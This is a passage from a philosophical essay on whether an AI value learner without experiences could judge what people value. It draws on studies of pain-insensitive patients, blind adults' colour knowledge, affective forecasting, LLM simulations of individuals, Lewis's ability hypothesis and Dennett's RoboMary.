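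Jarrett (2009) reports in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* that Danziger's team thought activity in these regions might reflect how emotionally significant and unpleasant a scene is, whether or not the viewer is re-creating the pain. The patients may therefore not have been simulating pain they had never felt. In the controls, but not the patients, physical arousal rose with activity in these regions. Jarrett suggests that the patients may have drawn on other kinds of distress, such as grief or being left out. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* mentions two more possibilities, that the regions respond to anything important and that the patients' brains developed unusually.

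If Jarrett is right, the patients did imagine something, using grief as a stand-in for pain. The learner has never grieved either, so it has no such stand-in. The experiments therefore show that people who have never felt pain can judge it fairly well, but not how well someone who has never felt anything could judge it.

### What blind people know about how things look

Colour is a better test in one respect, because people blind from birth have no obvious substitute for it. Blind adults know, for instance, that orange is more like red than like blue. This is more than the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke expected. He thought a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow but suppose that "yellow" named their texture.

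Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, studied how blind people learn what animals look like. They gave cards with animal names to twenty people born blind and to two groups of sighted people, one of twenty and one of thirty-five. Participants ordered some of the animals by size and height and sorted others into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. The researchers measured how similar the groups' piles were, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Blind and sighted people's piles matched well for shape (0.81) and texture (0.77) but much less well for colour (0.35).

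Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a bat is a flying mammal can infer that it has fur and is shaped rather like a bird. The blind participants differed most from sighted people on colour. If they had mainly remembered what sighted people had told them, they should have done best on colour, because it was the easiest to describe. Sighted people used the same few words for colour much more consistently than they did for shape or texture.

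Colour is harder to infer in this way, because knowing that polar bears, sheep and swans are white doesn't help much with the next animal. The blind participants, unlike the sighted ones, tended to put related animals in the same colour pile, so they seem to have used a sensible method that doesn't work for colour.

Much of what people value is probably like shape in this respect, and some of it is like colour. Someone who knew Ruth's age and circumstances could guess that she would want to dress herself without help. But even if they could imagine having a working arm, they could hardly guess that she cares most about being able to prune one particular apple tree, unless she had told somebody.

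The animal experiment also shows that an average can hide what individuals know. When the researchers averaged the rankings within each group, the blind and sighted groups put the animals in almost the same order by size and by height. But individual blind participants agreed with a reference ranking by size only about 50% of the time, compared with 81% for sighted participants. For height, the figures were 30% and 62%.

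In a more recent experiment, blind people inferred how things look from what other people want. For *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked nineteen blind and fifty-nine sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both groups gave more colours to a fairy-tale book than to an instruction manual. The sighted participants tended to mention books they owned. The blind participants reasoned that fairy-tale books are for children, and that bright colours hold a child's attention. To give this explanation, the blind participants had to know that children like bright colours, a valuing fact about an experience they themselves have never had.

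*Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that people with this condition associate colours with much the same emotions as everyone else, whether they see a colour patch or read the colour's name. The researchers suspect that adults get these associations from language and general knowledge. But people with red-green colour blindness still see many colours, and associating red with anger isn't the same as predicting that someone would hate a red bedroom.

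### Imagining an event compared with asking someone else

People who have all the usual abilities often predict their own reactions badly. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) asked undergraduates to predict how they would feel about a five-minute speed date (25 participants) or another student's evaluation of them (88 participants). Some had information about the event, which they could use to imagine it, while others knew only how another undergraduate had reacted. The forecasts based on another person's reaction were more accurate, although participants and independent judges expected the opposite. The Harvard Crimson's *Psych Study Investigates Predictors of Happiness* reports Gilbert's comment that people naturally want information about the event itself, even though it isn't the best guide.

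The learner could easily use the better method, because someone can forecast from another student's reaction without ever having enjoyed a date. They only have to assume that their own reaction will be similar.

A simple calculation shows when another person's report should predict your enjoyment of an event better than your imagination does. Suppose people's enjoyment, on a scale from 0 to 100, varies around the average with a standard deviation of 10. If you use one randomly chosen person's report as your forecast, your typical error is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, because both of you may differ from the average. If you average the reports of *n* people, the typical error is 10 × √(1 + 1/*n*), or about 11.5 points for three people and 10.5 for ten. Someone whose imagination is typically wrong by 12 points will therefore predict better by imagining the event than by asking one person,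 but asking three people will be more accurate than either.

Your typical error never falls below 10, however many people you ask, because the average contains no information about how you differ from everyone else. You have to get that information another way, perhaps by imagining the event. On these assumptions, a single report could have predicted reactions better than imagination did in Gilbert's experiments only if the undergraduates were very similar to each other or very bad at imagining their own reactions.

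Both may be true of a five-minute date, since students at one university have a lot in common and a first meeting with a stranger is hard to picture from a description. The results may not carry over to Ruth, whose reactions to three months of pain and ten years with a working arm could differ much more from other patients'. The method also requires someone who has already been through the event and reported on it honestly.

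### People who have been through it themselves

Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, found that people who have endured a hardship are often harsher than others towards someone who fails to cope with it, even though one might expect their memory of it to make them the best judges. Participants read about a person who gave up or behaved badly in a hard situation, then rated their compassion for the person or the person's competence. Some participants had never been in that situation, some were in it at the time, and some had come through it.

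| Situation | Participants | Rating | Never in it | In it now | Came through it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping into icy water | 54 | Compassion, 1–7 | 4.60 | – | 3.54 |
| A very tiring memory test | 135 | Competence, 0–100 | 47.4 | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| Unemployment | 227 | Compassion, 1–7 | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.36 |
| Bullying, where the victim turned violent | 323 across all the bullying stories | Compassion, 1–7 | 5.43 | – | 4.89 |
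| Bullying, where the victim kept going | As above | Compassion, 1–7 | 5.68 | – | 5.98 |

In the last row, where the victim was still coping, people who had been bullied felt slightly *more* compassion than others, though the difference could be due to chance. It fits earlier findings that people sympathize more with someone who is going through what they went through. Experience seems to make people harsher only towards those who fail to cope.

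Ruttan and colleagues attribute this to what people remember. Someone who has got over a divorce can recall that the year was the worst of her life, but she can't bring back the distress. She also knows that she got through it, so she underestimates how hard that was and wonders why other people can't do the same. In the unemployment study, people who had found work again thought unemployment was easier to overcome than either of the other groups did, and this partly accounted for their lower compassion.

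The memory test is evidence against the explanation that these people had simply learned that the hardship was not so bad. The researchers randomly assigned students to judge the other person while still tired from the test, a week after taking it, or without taking it. The students who judged while tired had learned as much about the test as those who judged a week later, but they were the most generous of the three groups. The unemployment study is less convincing on this point, since people who find work again may have had an easier time to begin with.

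These studies measured compassion, and none checked whether anyone correctly predicted how another person would feel. But Ruttan and colleagues also describe research by the psychologists Campbell, O'Brien and others that did. People who had heard a joke several times became worse at predicting how funny it would be to someone hearing it for the first time, because their own amusement had faded and they failed to allow for this.

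So the abilities that come with experience may not stay accurate enough for prediction. If Ruth's surgeon had the same operation fifteen years ago, he probably thinks he knows what she will go through. He may remember that he slept badly for weeks and still imagine something much milder than what she will feel. A forecaster that knew about his operation only from notes he made at the time would not make this mistake. Few people seem to realize how misleading experience can be. When the researchers asked 112 people which of two teachers would be more lenient towards a bullied pupil who had turned violent, 99 chose the teacher who had been bullied.

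### What AI systems can learn from text

All the people in these experiments had felt something, even those who had never felt pain or seen colour. Language models may be closer to the third-person value learner if they feel nothing, but whether they feel anything is disputed. They learn to predict text, most of it written by people who have had the experiences it describes.

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, compared the problem to studying an extinct alien species that had left behind only an archive of writing. How much could we learn about the aliens' senses? They gave several of OpenAI's early GPT models descriptions of pairs of stimuli, such as two colours in the codes used on web pages, together with three examples of human similarity ratings. The models then rated further pairs. The best correlations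 between a model's ratings and the human data were as follows:

| Kind of stimulus | Best correlation with human data |
|---|---|
| Musical pitch | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 0.89 |
| Colour | 0.89 |
| Spoken consonants | 0.57 |
| Taste | 0.54 |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 |

For pitch and consonants, the researchers could also measure how well human ratings agreed with each other, and GPT-4's ratings agreed with human ratings about as well. Its ratings reflected that notes an octave apart sound alike to Western listeners, even though they are further apart in frequency than many notes that sound less alike. GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but its improvement over the earlier models was no greater for colour than for pitch.

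These models are old now, and the experiment is interesting mainly because it shows how much sensory information text contains. But predicting similarity is not enough to predict value. A model could predict how similar people find the tastes of quinine and sugar without predicting which they prefer. The ratings were also averaged over many people, so they don't show whether a model could predict how any one of them hears or tastes.

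There were also signs that the models did not reach their answers the way people do. GPT-4 chose "turquoise" as the main name for 46 of 330 colour samples, whereas people chose it for 15. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) compared human ratings of how strongly people experience things through each sense with ratings from several GPT models. The larger models came close, but every model differed from the human raters more than those raters differed from each other.

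Hauptman and colleagues also gave their questions about fairy-tale books and manuals to a text-only version of GPT-4. Its answers correlated moderately with those of both blind and sighted people (0.50 for each). They also compared how many more colours each respondent gave to the more colourful object in a pair. On this measure, the model's answers correlated with blind people's (0.60) but not reliably with sighted people's (0.23). So the blind participants and the model may have learned some of the same things from language.

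When the model was asked why it had given a certain number of colours for an instruction manual, it began its explanation with "Most I've seen". The model had never seen a manual, but it had learned to write like people who write about manuals, who often have seen them. Neither this remark nor an accurate answer about manuals is evidence that the model knows what seeing a colour is like. A system can give the right answer without any of the abilities on Lewis's list.

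### Simulating particular people

Ruth's surgeon needs a forecast about Ruth rather than the average patient. Since 2024, researchers have tried to simulate particular people by giving a language model information about someone and instructing it to answer as that person would. The best-known result came from simulations of 1,052 Americans. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the simulations matched people's answers to a long-running social survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

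*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the current version of that research and uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also answered survey and personality questions and played five economic games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The simulations had to predict answers and choices that the researchers had withheld.

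| Way of predicting | Correct answers on the social survey | Average error in the games, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% | 0.39 |
| Giving everyone the commonest answer, or the average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Simulation from age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

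The second row gives a baseline for the earlier figure of 85%. On these numbers, someone who ignored individual differences and always gave the most common answer would be about 75% as accurate as the participants were about themselves. The best of these simulations closes roughly two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. This is real knowledge about individuals, but it is easy to overestimate if we forget how often people give the same answers as each other.

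Some of this knowledge came directly from the interviews, which contained the answer to about one survey question in ten. For about four in ten, they contained evidence from which the model could infer an answer. For instance, a participant who says she is a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. The model was nearly as accurate with much less information. Its accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers gave it only a random fifth of each interview.

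The survey asked about politics, religion, family and trust in institutions, so many of the answers express what people value, or at least say they value. The games tested what they would do when it cost them money, and here the extra information made no difference. No simulation did clearly better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. The simulated players came closer than real people to making the choices that would earn them the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people understand themselves but not how they act on their values when something is at stake.

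This matters for Ruth because her decision is more like a game with real stakes than a survey question. A model that had read everything she had written might correctly predict that she would call independence the most important thing in life, but still be wrong about whether she would go through three months of pain for it. Even a correct prediction of her choice would not show whether she had chosen what she valued or had acted out of fear, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

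### When a simulation describes a type instead of a person

Park and colleagues also looked for mistakes that other researchers had found in such simulations. One was that a simulation may resemble a generic person more than the person it is supposed to represent. Simulations based on demographic facts alone had this problem. They agreed 75% of the time with a simulation that had no information about the person, but only 61% of the time with the real person. When the model also had the person's interview and survey answers, agreement was 64% with the uninformed simulation and 73% with the real person.

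The simulations also made people's opinions too predictable from their politics. On a scale where 0 means no relationship between people's attitudes and their ideology and 1 means a perfect one, the average was 0.26 for the real participants, 0.57 for the simulations based on demographic facts, and 0.38 for those with the fullest information.

Such errors can cancel out across a group, so a simulation could be right about how many patients would accept an operation while being wrong about which ones. That would be accurate enough for a hospital estimating how many beds it needs, but not for Ruth. Conversely, Park and colleagues warn that simulations that predict each individual well can still make a population look too uniform.

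Training on other people's answers helped. A smaller model trained on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the questions it would be tested on reached 75.2% on the survey. A model trained the same way but with only demographic facts reached 62.2%. In the games, though, the trained models gave nearly everyone the same answer. This kept their average error low (about 0.24), but it didn't reflect knowledge of what each person values.

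The participants also changed their answers to about one question in five after only two weeks. Some of these changes were probably careless mistakes, but others may reflect questions on which people have no settled view. If Ruth says on Monday that she wants the operation and on Friday that she doesn't, a forecaster who predicts both answers correctly has not found out which of them expresses her values, and there may be no fact about which one does.

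### Experiences that nobody has had yet

In nearly all these tests, the forecaster could draw on what people in similar situations had said or done. Gilbert's students had another student's reaction, and Park's simulations used interviews and a model trained on a vast amount of human writing. These successes show that people's words and behaviour contain a great deal of information about what they value, but they don't show how well anyone could predict reactions to an experience that no one has had.

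Park and colleagues tested their simulations on five published psychology experiments, on topics such as how people assign blame. The simulations predicted well which experiments would have larger effects, but even the best of them exaggerated the typical effect about fivefold. Five experiments are too few to support much of a conclusion, and these asked people to react to fairly ordinary situations. Park and colleagues also cite evidence that simulations can sometimes predict the results of new interventions. But a new intervention can still produce a familiar feeling, as when an unfamiliar leaflet makes people angry.

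Researchers already want simulations to go further. *Conditional Endorsement* mentions a simulation of universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 simulated people. Such forecasts would be most useful for policies that few people have lived under, but those policies also have the least evidence to check the forecasts against.

Imagination might have an advantage when nobody has had an experience before. Suppose Ruth is considering a nerve stimulator that is the first of its kind, so no patient has felt the tingling it produces. She can try to imagine it by combining pins and needles, the feel of an electric toothbrush and the numbness after a dentist's injection. If she gets close, she will learn something from her own reaction, even without a theory of why people like some sensations and hate others. But if she combines the familiar sensations badly, the result may be nothing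 like the tingling.

To infer her reaction, a forecaster would need to know how her nervous system turns a new pattern of stimulation into liking or disliking. The idealized learner knows this, but no existing system does. A system trained on text would have to reason from what people have written about pins and needles and electric toothbrushes. It would be much like the patients who had to judge the gymnast's fall without seeing the gymnast's face.

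An experiment could compare the two methods. Researchers would describe the stimulator to people who had never used it and to an AI system, collect predictions of how much each volunteer would like the feeling, and then switch it on. The system would have to make its predictions before anyone had published a report of the tingling. Once the first few patients had described it, both Ruth and the system could use their reports, and Gilbert's results suggest that Ruth might then predict better by asking the patients than by imagining the feeling.

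## Giving the learner the missing abilities, or borrowing them

Unlike the learner, the first volunteers to wear the new stimulator will know what the tingling is like. Someone could try to build the missing abilities into the learner, or the learner could rely on people who already have them.

### Abilities without the experience

Lewis allowed that artificially produced "counterfeit traces" of an experience could take the place of the experience. If a surgeon rearranged your brain to match that of someone who tasted Vegemite last week, you could imagine and recognize the taste, though you had never tasted it. Alter's *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience* collects several such cases. In one, which Peter Unger described in 1966, scientists build a cell-for-cell duplicate of a man who has seen red. The duplicate plausibly knows what red is like as soon as they finish. By 1998, Jackson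 agreed that false memory traces were enough for knowing what pain is like.

If Lewis is right, the learner lacks the abilities only because nobody has installed them, so its deficit can be fixed. Installing them would give it no new information about people, and it already knows enough about human brains to help plan the surgery. But if Atiq is right that the important knowledge is acquaintance, traces of pain won't supply it, because only someone in pain is acquainted with pain.

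### A robot that installs them itself

In *Sweet Dreams* (2005), Dennett described a robot that makes this kind of repair without a surgeon. RoboMary is a standard "Mark 19" except that her cameras are black and white; the rest of her hardware can handle colour. She studies how other Mark 19s encode colours and writes software that adds the right codes to her own camera images, so that a ripe banana registers as yellow. When her colour cameras arrive, she notices no difference and has to check that they are there.

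One might object that she cheated by giving herself colour experiences early. Dennett therefore added a lock that turns every colour in her visual system to grey, whether she is seeing it or imagining it. Locked RoboMary gets around this in three steps:

1. She looks at a tomato, which appears grey to her, and records everything this sets off in the rest of her system. Dennett calls this total response state A.
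2. She builds a model of herself without the lock and finds out how it responds to a red tomato. This response is state B.
3. She lists the differences between A and B and alters herself until she is in B.

State B is the state that an experience of red would have caused in her, but it is not itself an experience of red. Once she is in it, seeing red will not surprise her.

Alter objects that the third step isn't reasoning. He compares proving from Euclid's axioms that the angles of a trapezoid add up to 360 degrees with using a device from the future that puts your brain into the state of someone who knows it. Even if the device works only while you are thinking about the axioms, you haven't deduced anything from them by using it. Dennett replies that the objection relies on an extravagant distinction between pure deduction and other ways of using one's knowledge to enlighten oneself.

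A learner that could complete the first two steps but couldn't rewrite itself would have a perfect description of state B and still be unable to imagine red. So RoboMary's story shows that the facts can guide a learner in building the abilities, but not that the abilities follow from the facts. In effect, Dennett gave Lewis's data-bank device the power to make a template from a description, which Lewis had said it need not have. People seem to have this power for some patterns. Dennett points out that a few words would let someone who had never seen or touched a triangle pick one out, and he asks why a few billion words couldn't do the same for red.

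Alter also thinks that state B contains phenomenal information. He argues that if Mary studied someone in state B from her black-and-white room, she couldn't tell whether that person's knowledge was about red or green. An ability theorist can reply that Mary could find out which things this person would recognize and imagine, and that there is nothing else to find out. Alter's argument works only if state B contains more than abilities, which is what the two sides disagree about. Beaton (2005) says in *What RoboDennett still doesn't know* that Dennett's argument depends on his claim that there is "no fact of the matter" about what subjective experience consists in.

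The repair would also be harder for the learner than for RoboMary. Robinson (2016) objects in *Dennett's denial of Mary's ignorance* that Dennett's account requires Mary to know her own current brain state, which she doesn't. The learner has complete data about people but not necessarily about itself, and it can't list the differences between A and B without knowing A.

RoboMary also has working colour hardware, so there is a fact about how seeing red would affect her, but there may be no fact about how pain would affect the learner. Its designers would have to build something in it that could respond to pain, then decide whose responses to copy. A learner modelled on Ruth might think three months of pain was too much, while one modelled on a tougher patient might think it was well worth it. The designers could learn from the data how each patient responds, but not which patient the learner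 should resemble.

### Machine counterparts of the three abilities

One ability on Lewis's list is recognizing an experience when you have it yourself. The obvious machine counterpart is a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories. A classifier could tell from a brain scan whether Ruth was in pain, but it would be detecting someone else's experience. The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) imagines a robot with excellent detectors but no sensations, which asks someone to take morphine to the sick bay because Luke is in terrible pain. At best, this robot knows that pain is something people go to great lengths to avoid.

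A closer counterpart would classify the machine's own internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could do this. He recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added that pattern to the model's activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The best performers, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which are now older models, noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time when the pattern was added at a suitable strength and place. Otherwise they were wrong or noticed nothing. In the capital letters example, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

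The counterpart of remembering is a stored trace. A file of Ruth's daily pain ratings isn't enough, since it preserves information about the pain without enabling anyone to call the pain to mind. The trace has to come from an earlier state of the system and affect what the system can do now. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers put the word "bread" in a model's reply where it didn't belong. When asked about the word, the model described it as an accident. When they also inserted the pattern for bread into the model's activity from before the reply, it described the word as intentional. Its answer apparently depended on a trace of its earlier state as well as on the written conversation. Since the researchers had planted that trace, the result suggests that false memories of this simple kind are already possible in machines. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also reports that models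 can detect concepts injected earlier.

The counterpart of imagining is a generative model, which produces new examples of a kind of thing. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave people and language models sixty puzzles that seem to require mental pictures. In one example, a capital D is turned 90 degrees to the left and a capital J is attached to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. A hundred people averaged 2.85 out of 5, OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 3.35, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 3.65, although the models received the puzzles only as text. When another OpenAI model, o3, generated a picture at each step, its average fell from 3.13 to 2.77.

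McCarty and Morales suggest the models may be using something more like language than pictures. They note that people who report no mental imagery also do almost as well as others on imagery tasks, and often say they use words. So a system can do some of what imagination does without anything like mental images. But Ruth also needs imagination to engage her desires. A program could generate an accurate account of her third month of pain, or even an accurate recording of her neural activity, without being any more inclined to avoid that pain.

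### Whether these functions are enough

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* describes Lewis's theory of mind as the origin of analytic functionalism. The theory defines pain, like wanting, by its causal role. Injury typically causes pain, and pain typically makes a creature try to escape. Lewis wrote in his postscript that part of this role is to enable one to recognize pain when it comes again. He also held that being pain and feeling painful are the same thing. If a machine's state played the whole role in the right way, he would not have thought there was a further question about whether it hurt.

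The learner has to be able to recognize, remember and imagine *pain* itself, so something in it has to do at least some of what pain does, even if only faintly. A classifier, a file and a generator are therefore not enough on their own. A part that merely printed the word "pain" at the right moments wouldn't qualify, but one that seized the learner's attention and made it want the state to end would come much closer.

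Critics of functionalism think a system could match all our functions and still lack our experience. The National Humanities Center's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) discusses whether Harry, a robot who passes for an ordinary American, is a person at all. His internal flow of information parallels ours, though he runs on different hardware. In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, Chalmers explains that phenomenal realists go further and think we can coherently conceive of a being with all the physical and functional properties of a conscious person but with different experiences or none. If so, describing the learner's functions can't by itself settle whether it feels anything. Lewis could reply that something can be conceivable without being possible.

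This disagreement needn't affect how well a repaired learner does its job. If Harry had once broken his shoulder, he would advise Ruth just as a human with the same functional organization would. He would wince when he imagined the third month and tell her it was worse than it sounded. The critics would say he still might not know what pain is like, but Ruth would get the same advice either way, so whether Harry feels anything matters more to him than to her.

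### What it might cost to simulate pain

Locked RoboMary never enters the state of seeing red, but her model of herself isn't locked and does enter it. If the model is detailed enough and functions are all that matter, then something has seen red during her research. Seeing a red tomato is harmless, but if the learner used the same method to learn about Ruth's shoulder, the model might suffer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this problem in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008). An AI that tried to predict a human being as accurately as possible might build a model that was itself a person. If it tested many hypotheses about someone in distress, it might create many people in distress and then delete them. If the learner compared a thousand treatment plans for Ruth by simulating her three months of recovery in full under each one, the simulations would add up to 250 years of recovery, much of it painful.

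Yudkowsky suggested a test that would clear a model only if it was definitely not a person. Because the test could wrongly reject harmless models, its designers wouldn't need an exact account of what makes something a person. This test is too lenient for pain, because a rat can suffer without being a person, and perhaps so could a simulation of the parts of Ruth's brain that make pain unpleasant. The learner would need a test that cleared only models that couldn't suffer. But if imagining pain properly means re-creating some of the urge to escape it, that test might reject every model able to imagine pain properly.

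The problem may arise even if the learner doesn't try to imagine anything. We assumed in earlier sections that it could calculate Ruth's reactions from her nervous system, and a sufficiently detailed calculation of everything her brain does for three months might itself be a simulation that suffers. Since the learner can reason without limit, it may find shortcuts that predict what she will say without reproducing what she goes through, but nobody knows how much they could predict this way.

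The designers might instead install the abilities and then block their use. Alter describes a similar case, in which a brain injury leaves a man called John unable to imagine, recognize or remember red. He later recovers these abilities without seeing anything red. Alter thinks John must have known what red was like all along, because otherwise it would be hard to explain why he recovered the abilities for red and not for green. Nemirow found inaccessible knowledge of this kind weird, since knowing what an experience is like is supposed to be immediate. An ability theorist could also say that John kept the ability and the injury masked it, as a glass stays fragile while packing material protects it. Whichever description is right, a blocked ability wouldn't help the learner judge Ruth's pain, because the block would prevent the suffering by stopping the learner from imagining the pain.

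### Leaving the valuing to people

Earlier patients have already been through the pain, and asking them about it causes little more. The learner could find those who resemble Ruth in the relevant ways, make sure they understand both her options, and correct for what they have forgotten. They would then judge whether the operation was worth it, and the learner would act on their judgement instead of trying to form its own.

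This arrangement works on several competing views of what the learner lacks. If knowing what pain is like is a set of abilities, the patients have them. If it is a form of acquaintance that lasts only as long as the pain, the learner can ask patients who are still in pain. On Lewis's theory of value, people's responses set the standard, so asking them is not a second-best method.

The learner needs the patients to tell it only whether Ruth should accept the pain, so they have to resemble Ruth rather than the learner. Their similarity to the learner would matter if it had to learn from them what the pain is like. The philosopher William Lycan, whom Dennett quotes, thought that one could know what an experience is like by hearing about it from someone who had been through it and was psychologically very similar to oneself. Dennett called this a startling concession, since people with normal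 colour vision could then simply tell Mary about red. Nobody is very similar to the learner, so it couldn't learn what the pain is like in this way.

Witnesses can disagree, though. *What Imagination Teaches* (Kind, 2018) discusses Paul's example of durian, a fruit that some people love and others find repulsive. Here the learner could look for tasters whose nervous systems respond to flavours as Ruth's does. It would be harder if two patients had similar pain and recoveries, but only one thought the operation had been worth it. The learner might discover that the satisfied patient lives alone and can now dress without help, in which case Ruth can consider which patient she is more like. But if the patients just give different weights to pain and independence, a third patient's opinion would break the tie without showing which weights were right for Ruth.

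Some witnesses have also changed too much to judge on behalf of the person who is deciding. Kind quotes Alan Arnette, who reached the summit of Everest on his fourth attempt and says that even attempting it will change your life. If it changed what he cares about, his enthusiasm may be weak evidence that a would-be climber should go, judged by her present standards. Asking only people who have never climbed is no better, since they don't know what it is like. The learner could interview the same people before and after they climb, but it would then have two sets of judgements and no neutral witness to choose between them.

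Borrowing is hardest when nobody has had the experience, but people who have had similar ones can still help. Kind calls this "imaginative scaffolding". One of her examples is a climber who has never been up Everest but has climbed Kilimanjaro and used ice axes and oxygen masks, and who can probably combine these memories into a fair idea of what climbing Everest is like. Alter mentions that the philosopher Paul Churchland used a model of how the brain processes colour to predict afterimages in colours that no surface ever shows, such as a yellow as dark as black. The learner could similarly predict an unfamiliar feeling and then ask a willing volunteer to try it.

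No human volunteer can find out what it is like to be a bat. Thomas Nagel argued that a person who imagines having webbed arms and hanging upside down learns only what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat. Bats can't tell us either, so if the learner wanted to judge how bad an injured wing is for a bat by imagining the injury, it would have to build that ability itself. Doing so might require creating something that feels as much pain as the bat does.
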